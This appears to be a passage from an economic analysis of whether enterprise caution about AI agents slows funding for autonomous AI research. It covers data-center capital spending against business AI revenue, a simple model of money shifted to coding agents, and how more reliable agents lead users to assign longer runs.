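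The companies that build data centers depend on the same future sales. Dubach compared their planned capital spending for 2026, about $690 billion, with $63.2 billion of business AI revenue, the low end of Dubach's estimate. The revenue equaled 9.2% of the investment, compared with roughly 28% at the peak of the telecom boom in the 1990s. This comparison overstates the gap, because data centers last for years and also serve advertising and ordinary cloud customers. Menlo's later and broader estimate of business spending would equal about 26% of the investment, which would still leave the builders dependent on future customers.

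In *Can enterprise AI pay for the boom?*, Vellante (2026) warns that the supply of computing capacity could catch up with demand before mainstream businesses find profitable uses for it, and names 2029 as the year of highest risk. The date is one analyst's forecast, but a delay of several years is plausible because developers have large cash reserves and have already contracted for much of their compute.

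If funding does fall in 2029, the effect will depend on how much AI research still relies on people. If OpenAI meets its goal of an automated AI researcher by 2028, caution in other sectors would reduce funding too late to delay that development. If research in 2029 still depends on people and ever more chips, several years of weak investment could delay it considerably. In either case, Google and Meta could keep funding research from advertising, so the shortage would slow the industry as a whole less than it would slow Anthropic.

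### How caution can push money into code

A firm that abandons a customer service agent may spend the money on coding agents instead. In the model, suppose cautious firms cut other AI spending by some amount and move a fraction *f* of it to coding. Developers lose *b* for each dollar cut and gain *a* for each dollar moved, so the direct contribution to autonomous AI rises only if

*f* > *b*/*a*

If developers put the same share of coding revenue and other revenue into autonomy (*a* = *b*), redirecting spending to coding agents can reduce the loss but never reverse it. If the share is twice as large for coding revenue, redirecting half of the money is enough to break even. Developers can buy the same chips with either kind of revenue, which suggests that *a* and *b* are fairly close. But strong sales of coding agents also influence what developers use those chips for, so *a* is probably larger.

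Some evidence suggests that firms concentrate their spending this way. AI News describes a survey in which software development and other IT work led in realized returns from agents. *Enterprise AI Spend Hits $176.8B as Projects Stall* (Blake, 2026) reports that US firms in a November survey by the data company Ocient were cutting weak AI projects and concentrating money on those that paid off. If the best returns are in software, this policy moves money there even if nobody intends it.

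Coding agents can also replace purchases of ordinary software. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. Technology and healthcare respondents reported this most often. A hospital that keeps agents away from patients may therefore still use them to write its scheduling software, paying for them from its software budget rather than taking money from another AI project.

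Budget data suggest that companies shift little money between AI projects. SaaStr reports that 55% of the increase in AI spending came from new budgets, 22% from software budgets and the rest from labor and other sources. Coding agents have grown mostly without taking money from other AI projects, so cancelling those projects would not necessarily increase the coding budget.

Developers can also shift their own effort toward code, as OpenAI did with Codex, but they want to sell agents for other work too. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) urges business leaders to extend agents beyond engineering. The company says it is working on the problems that have slowed progress in office work, such as missing context and vague tasks. A developer that needs revenue from cautious industries has a reason to build what those industries want, so their reluctance can increase research into their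 needs as well as reduce it.

The boundary between the two markets is also blurring. If a recruiter uses Codex to sort applications, OpenAI earns money outside software with an agent it first built for programmers. Coding and operating computer systems or other agents still account for nearly 75% of the messages OpenAI's enterprise customers send to agents, even though many of the fastest-growing groups of users work in other departments.

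### Reliability and longer runs

Programmers also want agents they can trust, so coding customers might pay for the reliability and control that cautious buyers demand. But when an agent becomes more reliable, people can either supervise it as much as before and get fewer mistakes, or supervise it less and accept as many mistakes as before.

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of making a serious mistake in each hour of work. Over a run of *L* hours, the chance of at least one mistake is

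1 − 0.95^*L*

If an agent has a 5% chance of making a mistake each hour, a four-hour run has about a 19% chance of a mistake. If the developer reduces the hourly chance to 1%, the chance for the same run falls to 4%. But a buyer who accepted the old risk can use the whole improvement for more autonomy, letting the agent work for 20 hours with about an 18% chance of a mistake.

Usage data suggest that many people respond to more reliable agents at least partly by assigning longer tasks or more of them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex users conducted for OpenAI, found that the share of individual users who gave the agent at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. An automated classifier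 estimated the task lengths, and greater ability may explain the change as much as greater reliability.

Supervision can improve at the same time. OpenAI reports that the customers that use its products most set rules for where agents may work, what data they can read, when they may act and which decisions a person must review. Like Citi's ban on deployment by agents, these rules don't limit how long an agent works alone.

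### Decisions that customers don't make

Developers choose how much freedom to give agents inside their own companies. Johnston and colleagues found that in June, Codex produced 99.8% of the output that OpenAI's staff generated with Codex and ChatGPT, compared with 63.3% at other organizations. OpenAI's staff have no usage limit. Even the median employee in a legal role there generated 13 times as many tokens as in November 2025, so caution at law firms evidently doesn't determine how quickly OpenAI's lawyers increase their use, let alone its researchers. Outside buyers can affect this internal use mainly by changing how much money and how many chips the company has.

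The effect of caution in other industries therefore depends on several assumptions about money and timing.

| Effect of caution elsewhere | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| No brake | Chips limit research more than money does, and investors keep funding developers until AI does most AI research itself |
| Delayed brake | Investors lose confidence in sales outside software while research still needs far more compute, and developers with other income don't make up the difference |
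| Push toward code | Firms or developers move enough money and staff into coding to outweigh the lost revenue |

Caution in other sectors can speed up work on autonomy at first and slow it later. A bank that cancels a customer service agent project in 2026 and buys more coding agents may speed up that work that year, but contribute to a shortage of investment in 2029 if it never returns to the cancelled project.
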